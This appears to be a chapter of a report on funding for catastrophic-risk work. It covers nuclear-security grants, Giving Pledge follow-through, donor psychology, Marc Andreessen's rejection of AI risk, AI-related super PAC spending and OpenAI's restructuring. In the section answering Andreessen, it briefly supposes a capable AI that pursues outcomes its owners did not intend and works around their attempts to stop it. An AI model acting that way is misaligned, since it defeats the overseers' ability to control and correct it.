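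By 2024, nearly half of the ten established organisations had replaced at least some of the money, though most still worried about the future. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million of its last grants on bringing in new people and more varied voices. A few grantees told its evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly because funding was short.

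The Carnegie Corporation of New York has funded nuclear work since 1983 and is now the field's largest private donor. Its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) describes a joint fund of up to $10.2 million over two years, with up to $4 million from Carnegie. The other founding members were Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The Swedish Global Challenges Foundation joined in January 2026.

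That month the consortium announced its first grants, which gave $5.44 million to 12 projects out of nearly 500 applications. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that the proposals the funders considered promising totaled more than $68 million. The grants covered about 8% of that amount, so funding was evidently not limited by a shortage of projects.

On the same day, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) listed grants that included about $3 million for consortium projects. The two announcements total roughly $10.7 million without double counting. That leaves out some of what private donors give annually, but MacArthur alone used to average $15 million a year.

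Persbo and Seyle, who work for PAX sapiens, think more money is unlikely unless donors change their priorities or their expectations about impact, have their concerns addressed, or face new incentives. The consortium has settled on a looser standard than MacArthur's. In its *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), Carnegie Corporation of New York asks applicants for a "clear, plausible link" between their work and a lower risk. This standard tests the argument for a project rather than its results, so the funders must choose among several hundred plausible arguments.

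## What signers of the Giving Pledge did with their money

Unlike the MacArthur Foundation's money, which already belonged to a charity, most large fortunes still belong to people, who may sincerely intend to give them away later. The Giving Pledge offers the best public record of whether such people follow through.

Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched the Pledge in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, while they are alive or in their wills. They can choose any charity, and the promise has no legal force. More than 250 individuals, couples and families have signed, including Larry Ellison in 2010, Elon Musk in 2012 and Sam Altman in 2024, according to Jacobin's *What the Giving Pledge Really Gave Us* (2025).

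### How many kept the promise

The fullest count is the Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15*, from July 2025. The institute is a progressive American think tank that wants higher taxes on wealth and stricter rules for foundations, and it called the Pledge "unfulfilled, unfulfillable". It looked up what had happened to the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year:

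| Situation in 2025 | Original signers |
|---|---|
| Still billionaires | 32 |
| No longer billionaires, mostly because they gave money away | 7 |
| No longer billionaires, mostly for business reasons | 4 |
| Dead | 14 |

The 32 remaining billionaires had a combined $908 billion, up 283% since 2010, or 166% after inflation. The institute found that Laura and John Arnold were the only living original signers who had given away half their wealth. They had donated $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left. Of the 22 American signers who had died, including some who joined later, eight had given away at least half. Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, gave away his whole $8 billion fortune.

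The institute's test for living signers is harsh on those whose remaining wealth grows after they give, because it divides a person's gifts by the sum of those gifts and the person's current wealth. Suppose someone worth $10 billion signed in 2010 and gave away half that day. If the other $5 billion then grew by 283% to about $19 billion, the test would show that the donor had given only 21%. The pledge also allows signers to wait until death to give, so living signers can't have broken it.

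The figures for dead signers are also uncertain. The institute puts the combined wealth of the 14 original signers who died at $59 billion, but that of all 22 dead signers, including those 14, at $43.4 billion. It also lists eight who kept the promise and 13 who fell short, which leaves one of the 22 unaccounted for, perhaps because it counted Feeney separately. In *Slow Philanthropy*, Bradach (2026), a co-founder of the consultancy Bridgespan, warns that there is little public information about estates and that the counts may miss money that living donors have firmly committed but not yet paid. Fewer than half of the dead signers, either eight or nine of 22, appear to have kept the promise, although some of their estates are not yet settled.

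*George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the Pledge called the report "misleading" for excluding gifts to foundations. This doesn't seem to fit the institute's published figures, since the Arnolds passed the test with gifts that went mostly to their own foundation. In March 2026, the Pledge's interim head, Taryn Jensen, gave a better answer in *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026), saying that many signers had already met their commitments, others were working toward them, and the Pledge had helped build norms "where few existed".

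Those norms may be weakening. Only four people or families signed in 2024 and 14 in 2025, and Thiel says he has encouraged signers to take their names off.

### Foundations and donor-advised funds

The original signers had given an estimated $206 billion by 2025, but 80% of it went to private foundations, which are charities usually funded and controlled by one family. At least another $5 billion probably went to donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let the money reach charities later. A signer can therefore fulfill the pledge before any of the money reaches a working charity.

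US law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), also from the Institute for Policy Studies, found that the median payout among the 144 foundations with endowments above $1 billion was 5.1% in 2024. Foundations' investments earned about 7.2% a year over five years, so a foundation that pays the minimum tends to grow. The law sets no minimum for donor-advised funds. Four of the largest providers of these accounts held $6.84 for every dollar they granted in a year.

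These numbers are less damning than the institute suggests. Holding $6.84 for each dollar granted means paying out nearly 15% a year, almost three times the rate of the big foundations, though this is an average and some accounts may pay out nothing. The living original signers' own foundations paid out a median 9.2% in 2023. At that rate, with returns of 7.2%, a foundation shrinks by roughly 2% or 3% a year, so the typical signer's foundation is spending down its money, though slowly.

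### Four fortunes in 2026

Signing the Pledge is a poor guide to how much a particular billionaire gives. These are Forbes's estimates, as Lake and John (2026), in *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*, report them:

| | Signed the Pledge | Share of fortune given away |
|---|---|---|
| George Soros | Never | 76% |
| MacKenzie Scott | 2019 | About 40% |
| Warren Buffett | 2010 | About 30% |
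| Jeff Bezos | Never | About 1.7% |

Soros has committed more than $32 billion since 1984, mostly through his own foundations, which had distributed about $21 billion of it by 2024. Bezos's gifts of Amazon shares in 2026 came to less than 0.3% of his stake. In 2020 he promised to give $10 billion by 2030 for work on climate change, and by autumn 2026 his Earth Fund had granted about $2.4 billion. To give the rest by 2030, the fund would have to grant about $1.9 billion a year, roughly five times its average so far.

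Scott, Bezos's former wife, received more than $38 billion in their 2019 divorce. She has since given away $26 billion, and her remaining fortune keeps growing because Amazon's shares have risen. According to a headline in Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026), she gave a third of the $19.2 billion that Americans donated in "megagifts" in 2025.

Buffett died on 1 December 2026, aged 96. He had given away at least $66 billion and left about $157.5 billion, according to *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?* (Hanson, 2026). The sum he left is about 85 times what AI-safety funders expect to give in 2026. In his pledge letter, *My Philanthropic Pledge* (2010), Buffett promised that charities would spend all the proceeds within ten years of the settlement of his estate. "Nothing will go to endowments," he wrote. Under the plan he left, his remaining shares must go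 to four family foundations by the end of 2034, but Hanson points out that this deadline doesn't apply to spending the money. His three children must agree unanimously on how to distribute it, according to *Where Warren Buffett's $157B fortune goes next* (Sorace, 2026).

### Why the money waits

American households with more than $500 million give away about 1.2% of their assets a year, and Bradach says this share was roughly the same in 2023 as in 2017. Bridgespan estimated in Inside Philanthropy's *The Richest Americans Are Sitting on $4 Trillion* (2018) that a family would have to give away more than 11% of its fortune a year to halve it in 20 years. The estimate implies investment returns of about 8.5% a year. At that return, a fortune whose owner gives away 1.2% a year quadruples in 20 years. The owner can therefore give more money each year and still get further from having given away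 half.

Founders who want to keep control of their companies have a particular reason to delay giving, because they can vote their shares for life and leave them to charity in a will.

American donors can deduct a gift when it enters a foundation or donor-advised fund, so they have no tax reason to distribute the money quickly after that. The law also caps the deduction at a share of the donor's yearly income, which makes it less useful to a founder who owns billions in shares but has little taxable income. But a gift made during life can reduce income tax and also shrinks the taxable estate, so taxes alone don't explain why so many people wait until they die to give.

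Katherine Lorenz, who leads the Pledge's group for younger family members, says in *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates' Giving Pledge* (Fore, 2026) that she sees children telling their parents to give the money away faster, and that the older generation is sometimes the obstacle. Her account contradicts the common assumption that heirs are another cause of delay because giving reduces their inheritance. However, the heirs who join such a group are probably keener on giving than most.

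Choosing recipients also takes work, and many donors won't delegate it. Bradach says most wealthy donors spend at most a day a week on philanthropy, yet major donors commonly insist on approving expenses as small as $10,000. They also fear failure more in charity than in business. Two great successes out of ten would please them as investors, but as donors they worry about the money wasted on the other eight. Nothing forces a decision, so the easiest course is to leave the money invested. Bradach has met donors over 75 who say they will give away most or all of their wealth but have no plan for doing it.

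Only about half of American estates worth $50 million or more report any gift to charity. The estates that report a gift leave about 40% of their value to charity on average. The money can also take years to arrive. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who signed the Pledge, died in 2018, and his estate made a $3.1 billion bequest in 2025.

Institut Mallet's *For Giving Pledgers It's The Will Not The Way* argues that one could reasonably read these barriers as rationalisations, since Soros and Feeney got past them, and conclude that the ultra-wealthy show what they want by what they do. Bridgespan is paid to advise donors, so it has some reason to prefer the gentler view that the barriers are real. Each view is probably right about different donors. But the sceptical view is strong on the difficulty of choosing where to give, because a donor who finds that too hard can delegate it, and Scott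 has shown that a billionaire can give quickly.

### The case for giving later

Some donors delay giving deliberately. A donor who invests $100 million at 5% for ten years has $163 million to give, and may also have learned which projects work. Waiting lets the donor do more good if the problem will be just as serious in ten years and cost no more to work on.

The argument for waiting is weaker for a danger that may come soon, because money can't prevent a catastrophe that has already happened. Suppose a dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk whenever it is spent. Investing the money at 5% for ten years then does more good than giving it now only if more than 61% of the risk lies beyond those ten years. Someone who thinks half of the danger from AI will come in the next decade would do more good by giving now, because $100 million would grow to $163 million but do only as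 much good as $81 million spent today. If the risk of nuclear war is about the same every year, the argument for waiting still holds, because most of the next century's risk would still lie ahead in 2036.

The calculation leaves out changes in what money can buy. Early grants can pay to train people who make later grants useful, while a donor who gives after many others may find the best projects already funded. The calculation also assumes that the donor will eventually give. At least 13 of the 22 dead signers had given less than they promised, so the value of giving later should also be discounted for the chance that the donor won't give the full amount.

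### Where large gifts go

Faster giving alone would do little to reduce existential risk. Ultra-wealthy Americans, usually defined as people worth at least $30 million, gave $107 billion in 2025, 43% more than in 2022 (Randall, 2026, *US ultra wealthy gave $107bn in 2025 as philanthropy reshapes wealth planning*). AI-safety philanthropists gave about $0.57 billion that year, and private funding for nuclear security was about $47 million a year at Toma's last count. Even if all of that money had come from ultra-wealthy Americans, it would have been about 0.6% of their giving. Including work on engineered pandemics would raise that share, but it would still be small.

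The institute estimates that the living original signers who are still billionaires would have to donate another $367 billion to bring their giving up to half today. If the same 0.6% of that went to AI safety and nuclear security, those causes would receive about $2.1 billion. This one-time sum is only slightly more than the $1.85 billion that AI-safety funders expect to give in 2026, so donors' choice of causes matters more here than how long they wait to give.

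Their largest gifts have mostly gone to established institutions. Bradach reports that universities, hospitals and similar bodies have received roughly 80% of the biggest commitments, although most major donors say publicly that they want social change, such as better access to health care or action on climate change. Some university gifts may pay for research on pandemics or AI without being counted as catastrophic-risk funding. The gifts Scott announced in 2026 included $70 million for meals for older people and $42 million for a university. Bezos funds preschools, help for homeless families and climate work.

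These are familiar problems with recipients who exist today. Bridgespan's figures suggest that donors also find it easier to give to universities than to most other causes. Between 2015–17 and 2023–25, the annual value of US gifts of at least $10 million rose by 18%. Excluding Scott's gifts and those to higher education, it fell by 14%.

### How people judge very large losses

Psychologists have found that people's concern grows much more slowly than the number of victims. In an American survey, Desvousges and colleagues (1992) asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. They told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88. However, the survey described even the largest number as only about 2% of the bird population, so some respondents in each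 group may have concluded that the problem was small.

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People seemed to care about the proportion of victims saved. A small reduction in extinction risk looks especially bad by this standard, since it amounts to a tiny proportion of an enormous loss.

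People also give more when they can picture the one person they are helping. *Sympathy and Callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports an experiment in which participants earned $5 for an unrelated task and could then donate some of it to a hunger charity. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Participants who received both the story and the statistics gave $1.43. Charities that work to prevent catastrophes can't show donors a particular person who would otherwise have died.

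In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked a total of 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked extinction as the worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or the one between 80% and 100% dead. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued, using 99% instead of 80%, that the second is far greater, because only extinction also rules out everyone who might have lived later.

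In the British public sample, only about 23% agreed that the second difference was greater. The share rose to about 44% when the victims were zebras, and to about 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. It reached about 77% when the researchers said survivors would build an extremely good future. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths, and think about the lost future only when something prompts them to.

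This result alone can't explain much of the funding shortage. Participants thought humanity should prevent its extinction, and a donor who cares only about the immediate deaths still has reason to pay to prevent eight billion of them. Someone who considers the death of 80% of humanity nearly as bad as the death of everyone should be eager to fund work on pandemics and nuclear war. The result matters more for dangers that donors consider very unlikely, where the value of future generations may decide whether the money seems worth spending.

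None of these four studies sampled wealthy donors. Deborah Small, who ran the Rokia experiment with colleagues, acknowledged in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Billionaires and Their Advisers Say Keeps Them From Giving More* (2024) that empirical research on billionaires is not easy. Wealthy donors might judge numbers better than students do, because they can hire staff to compare charities. They might also judge them worse, since $1 million and $10 million can feel much the same to someone with $10 billion.

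### What moves major donors

The evidence on why wealthy donors give comes mostly from interviews and advisers' experience, so it shows what donors say about their motives but can't establish how much each motive matters. Personal history comes up often. Soros, who survived the Nazi occupation of Budapest with false papers, attributes his giving to that experience and funds work on democracy and human rights. Jorge Pérez, a property developer in Miami, gave the city's art museum a collection and cash worth $40 million. Few living billionaires have a comparable personal tie to human extinction.

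Recognition also matters to donors. The museum now carries Pérez's name, and he told the Associated Press that he wants to leave a legacy. He said he urges other rich people to give for "very selfish reasons", including that it feels good and improves the place where they live. Donors to AI safety don't get their name on a building, and they may face ridicule if the danger turns out to be imaginary. One wealthy person told Bradach that fear of being judged causes much of the hesitation, especially among people used to thinking of themselves as the smartest in the room.

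Donors seem to trust one another more than they trust research. The Hewlett Foundation spent eight years trying to produce better information about charities, then stopped because the effort had made little difference to how the wealthy gave. Donors wanted to do their own research. Open Impact's *The Giving Journey* (2018) likewise argues that donors' values and beliefs matter more than metrics, and that advisers have been wrong to assume more metrics will lead to more giving. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save the most lives per dollar, has directed more than $2.6 billion to charities, but over half of that came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

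By contrast, Bradach has seen groups of donors commit money when a trusted peer endorses a project, sometimes to a degree that no report could have achieved. Marie Dageville, who became a billionaire when the data company Snowflake listed its shares, says a conversation with a Pledge signer persuaded her to let charities decide how to spend her grants. A cause with few wealthy supporters has few people who can persuade other donors this way, however good its estimates of the risk.

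## Marc Andreessen and the wealthy who reject the case for AI risk

Some wealthy people have looked at the case for AI safety and rejected it. The best known is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who thinks the danger of extinction is imaginary and the proposed remedies are harmful. Better tax breaks or clearer results would not persuade him to donate.

Andreessen gave his reasons in two essays in 2023. His firm, a16z, published the first, *Why AI Will Save the World*, in June. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). In October, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) extended the argument to technology in general.

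### The argument and the replies

Andreessen's first premise is that AI has no goals of its own. He says it is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it won't come alive and decide to kill someone any more than a toaster will.

Most arguments for AI risk do not depend on the machine being alive. A chess program has no desire to win, but it chooses moves that lead to winning. The worry is that a far more capable system will choose actions that lead to outcomes its owners did not intend, and will work around their attempts to stop it. A reasonable person can think this unlikely. Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster also fits badly with his forecast that AI will become "the control layer for everything in the world". He assumes that people will stay in charge of it, which is the point in dispute.

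He also calls the fear of extinction unscientific because those who hold it can't say what would prove them wrong, which is a fair complaint about some of them. Researchers can't run an experiment on extinction, but they can test smaller claims, such as whether a model disobeys instructions that conflict with a goal its developers gave it. Andreessen's own forecast that AI will not destroy the world has the same weakness, because he names no observation that would change his mind.

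Unless he thinks the money does harm, he would also have to be nearly certain of his view to justify giving nothing. By the earlier estimate, this year's AI-safety giving is worth it to Americans if it cuts the risk by at least 1 in 1.8 million. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000, and thinks the money removes a thousandth of it, should still approve, because that is a reduction of 1 in a million.

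His second premise is that fear of AI is one more panic in a series that includes electric lighting, cars and the internet. He concedes that a panic may inflate a legitimate concern. Past false alarms are a reason to discount new ones, but not to treat the risk as close to zero. Suppose people had feared that each of 100 earlier inventions would end humanity, and had been wrong every time. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a chance of 1 in 102 for the next one. Most of those inventions could never have killed everyone, so the true chance could be much lower, but their harmlessness is also weak evidence about a technology that perhaps could.

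Andreessen admits that some of the people warning about AI helped invent it. He suspects them of dramatising the danger to claim credit for the importance of their work, and advises readers to watch what they do, because they are still building it. Jones's less cynical explanation for why they keep building is that no company wants to fall behind its rivals.

The third premise is that regulation protects incumbents. Economists speak of "Baptists and bootleggers", after the campaign for Prohibition in the United States. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from selling it illegally. Andreessen thinks sincere campaigners for AI rules are similarly giving cover to companies that want to shut out competitors. He points out that the banks considered "too big to fail" are now much larger, despite the law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to deal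 with them.

Large companies can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin a start-up. That is a serious objection to some proposed laws, but it is not a good reason to oppose funding research, because a grant to study how models work keeps nobody out of the market.

The final premise is that delaying AI causes deaths. In the manifesto, Andreessen says that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a one-year delay would cause 20 million deaths, or 0.25% of the world's population. If we count only people alive today, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk below that should therefore oppose the delay, but someone who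 puts it at 5% should accept the delay if it removes more than a twentieth of the risk.

Opposing a pause is therefore a coherent position for a sceptic, and perhaps a humane one. But much of what AI-safety donors fund does not slow AI down, and some of it is work that Andreessen recommends. He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and calls for "major efforts" to use it in cyberdefence and biological defence. By his own argument, he has a reason to fund that part of the field.

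Andreessen seems not to have changed his mind since. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026) is a reissue of a conversation from October 2023. According to an undated a16z summary of another discussion, he said that AI will expand human capability rather than replace it. His spending is the best evidence of his recent views.

### Political money on both sides

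In August 2025, Andreessen helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates). It supports light regulation and a single federal rulebook that would override state laws. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its official filing, shows that it received $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker based on official filings.

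The group's own totals are higher. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the group was announcing more than $140 million, while Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows filings of $75.5 million for the main committee through the end of March. The larger figure includes affiliated groups, one of them a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

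The opposing network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. The AI company Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it goes to influencing elections (Anthropic, 2026). Individual donors to the network's super PACs include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million (Citation Needed, *Public First*).

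| | Leading the Future | Public First (to 22 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Largest named individual donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; the Brockmans, $25 million together | Anthropic employees, $3.2 million together |
| Spent on races for Congress | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Most spent on one candidate | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |

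Public First could spend more than the table shows it raising because its parent nonprofit also supplied money. The nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic arm in one quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's condition bars using its own gifts this way, though they may free other donors' money for elections. Those donors' identities are mostly secret. In June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given only $20 million so far. If the total is right, about three-quarters of it came from other donors.

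Neither side gained much from its spending. Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state law on AI safety, lost his primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's biggest bet in these races was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

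Win rates are a poor guide to influence, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who were certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the cryptocurrency industry doing this. Leading the Future, which modelled itself on that industry's network, also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats. Some of the winners may be grateful, and the group still has just over $20 million left to reward or threaten members of Congress.

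Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in political donations from AI companies, their executives and their investors on both sides. That is about a tenth of what AI-safety funders expect to give this year, so politics has not taken up the money that would otherwise have gone to safety. Whether the donations raise or lower the risk depends on the laws they help to pass or block.

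### Belief or interest

Andreessen ended his 2023 essay by saying he and his firm were thrilled to back as many AI engineers as they could. An investor like that has a much stronger selfish reason to oppose regulation than to fund safety. For someone who owns $1 billion of AI shares, a $25 million political gift pays for itself if it raises the value of the shares by 2.5%. By comparison, the selfish billionaire in the telescope example got back a hundredth of a cent for each dollar spent on reducing extinction risk.

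AI investors can also free ride on one another, since lighter rules help all of them. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans supplied $75 million of Leading the Future's $80.8 million, about 93%, and most other investors let them pay. That suggests the four either care about the cause for reasons beyond profit or own enough to profit even when they pay for almost all of it.

The gifts don't reveal whether donors are acting on belief or self-interest, because an investor who sincerely thinks AI will save lives and a cynical one both have reason to fund Leading the Future. The motives of those who support regulation are also hard to judge. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models, which could include its own, but critics suspect that the rules it favours would help its business. Brockman doesn't fit the bootlegger theory well, since he runs one of the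 largest incumbents and is paying to prevent stricter rules. His gift also doesn't show that he dismisses the danger, because someone who takes it seriously could still prefer one federal law to fifty state ones.

Views that Andreessen held before he invested would be better evidence of whether his investments shape his opinions. They are hard to find, because he made his first fortune from a web browser in the 1990s and has had a financial interest in technological optimism ever since. In the manifesto, he applies the same reasoning to nuclear power, and calls the caution that held it back perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. This consistency makes it less likely that he invented his views on AI to protect his shares, though he might hold them less firmly without the shares.

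Acting against one's own interest is stronger evidence. Axios reports that employees of Google and OpenAI have given money to Public First's main super PAC. An OpenAI employee who donates is opposing a network that the company's president helps to fund, and perhaps lowering the value of their own shares. A comparable sceptic would be an investor who sold every AI holding and still opposed regulation, or one who said in advance what evidence would change their mind and then changed it. Andreessen demands the second of his opponents but has not done it himself.

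The sceptics could fairly reply that a financial interest doesn't necessarily make them liars, and people often sincerely believe what they profit from believing.

Fundraisers could use new evidence to win over a donor whose doubt is sincere, but a donor whose doubt depends on the shares they own will probably find a reason to dismiss it.

### How much disbelief can explain

Surveys give a rough idea of how common Andreessen's view is. In a late 2023 survey that Jones cites, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the researchers gave a median answer of 5%. The median was 10% when the question specified that people had failed to control the AI. Most people the team contacted did not reply, and those who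 worry about AI may have been more likely to respond.

In a survey of 119 chief executives at a Yale summit, reported by CNN in June 2023, 34% said AI could destroy humanity within ten years, another 8% said within five, and 58% said this could never happen and that they were not worried. Yet when asked whether talk of an AI catastrophe was overstated, 58% said it was not. At least 16% must have said both that they were not worried and that the danger was not overstated, so small changes in wording matter. The survey is three years old, and opinion may have changed since. The closest equivalent for investors is the bond market, which is weak evidence of what billionaires think.

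Chief executives are not a sample of billionaires, but suppose that 42% of Altrata's 3,800 or so billionaires, about 1,600 people, share the concern. If 40 of them fund AI safety, which is probably a generous guess, one in 40 of the concerned is giving. Converting every sceptic would raise the number of donors from 40 to about 95 if the converts gave at the same rate. On these numbers, disbelief explains a little over half of the billionaires who don't fund AI safety, and the rest share the concern but don't give for some other reason.

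The answer changes if concern has to be strong enough to affect what someone does. People can tell a pollster that AI could destroy humanity without being prepared to act on it. If only 5% of billionaires hold the belief firmly, about one in five of those 190 people gives. If all the others came to believe it as firmly and gave at the same rate, there would be about 800 donors, so disbelief would be the main explanation for why so few give now. The surveys don't show which number is closer, because respondents were asked about the danger but not whether they thought a donation could reduce it.

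## OpenAI: from donated safety money to AI company and foundation

Elon Musk accepts much of the case that Andreessen rejects, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied. In July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, with the help of $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.

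The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Several other grants paid computer scientists to study how a machine could learn what people want by watching them, or how it could explain its decisions. Musk was worth roughly $12 billion at the time, so the gift was about 0.08% of his fortune.

Musk was especially worried about Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. University research would do nothing to reduce Google's lead, and by the end of 2015 he was helping to start a rival.

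### The billion-dollar nonprofit

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and a group of researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Its stated purpose, which Impala's *OpenAI Inc* reproduces, was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders assumed that somebody would build AGI whatever they did, and wanted the builder to be an organisation that owed nothing to shareholders.

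OpenAI was a different kind of project from the grants of that summer. It did some safety research, but it mainly worked to make AI more capable. A donor who supported it for the sake of safety was betting on who would build AGI.

The founders said that backers, including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion. OpenAI has since said that it received about $135 million in all, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million of the other donors' money. Musk's side later put his share at about $38 million.

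About 13% of the announced money arrived, so anyone who had counted the $1 billion as philanthropy in 2015 would have overstated it by a factor of more than seven. The backers didn't necessarily break their word, since OpenAI had said at the start that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in its first few years, and it changed course before it could have needed the whole sum.

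### Why donations could not pay for the computers

Researchers were finding that AI systems improved when trained with more computing power. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its budget. The next year it published an analysis showing that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three to four months, which is more than a tenfold increase each year. Nobody's computing bill rose that fast, partly because chips get cheaper, but $135 million was clearly not going to last.

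By OpenAI's account, its leaders concluded in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. Musk agreed, writing in a 2018 email that OpenAI later published, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." They fell out over control. OpenAI says Musk wanted to be majority shareholder and chief executive of a new company, and then suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018.

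Philanthropy is too small for this kind of spending. In March 2026 OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round. Fore reports in *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard,’ Americans gave a record* that Americans gave $617.2 billion to all causes in 2025, of which foundations gave $117 billion. OpenAI's round was therefore larger than a year's grants from all U.S. foundations. Investors could supply that much because they expected a profit.

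### A cap on profits, and its removal

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit's control and limited how much each investor could make, aiming to attract investors without abandoning its purpose. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Any return above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

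The work moved from the nonprofit to the company. ChatAI's *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants to Address AI’s Impact* says that the nonprofit's own spending dropped from $51 million in 2018 to about $3.3 million after the move.

The cap would have mattered most if OpenAI had become more profitable than any company before it. A company that built AGI might earn trillions of dollars, and under the 2019 rules most of that could have gone to the nonprofit. As OpenAI grew, investors wanted ordinary shares with no limit on returns.

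In October 2025, OpenAI turned its company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The investor in the example could now keep all $5 billion. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

In exchange, the foundation gets its 26% from the first dollar instead of waiting for investors to reach their caps. It is better off if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, and probably worse off if AGI produces the enormous wealth the founders designed the cap for. It kept some of that upside through rights to more shares, which pay off if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

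### What the stake is worth, and who controls it

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. This made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation.

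The foundation's stake is almost certainly worth more now than the roughly $130 billion that Olson (2026) gave in October in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. That figure is 26% of the $500 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI a year earlier. The March 2026 round valued the company at $852 billion. If the foundation still has 26%, its shares are worth about $220 billion at that price, not counting the rights. New shares may have reduced the percentage, and the foundation would get less than the quoted price if it sold such a large holding.

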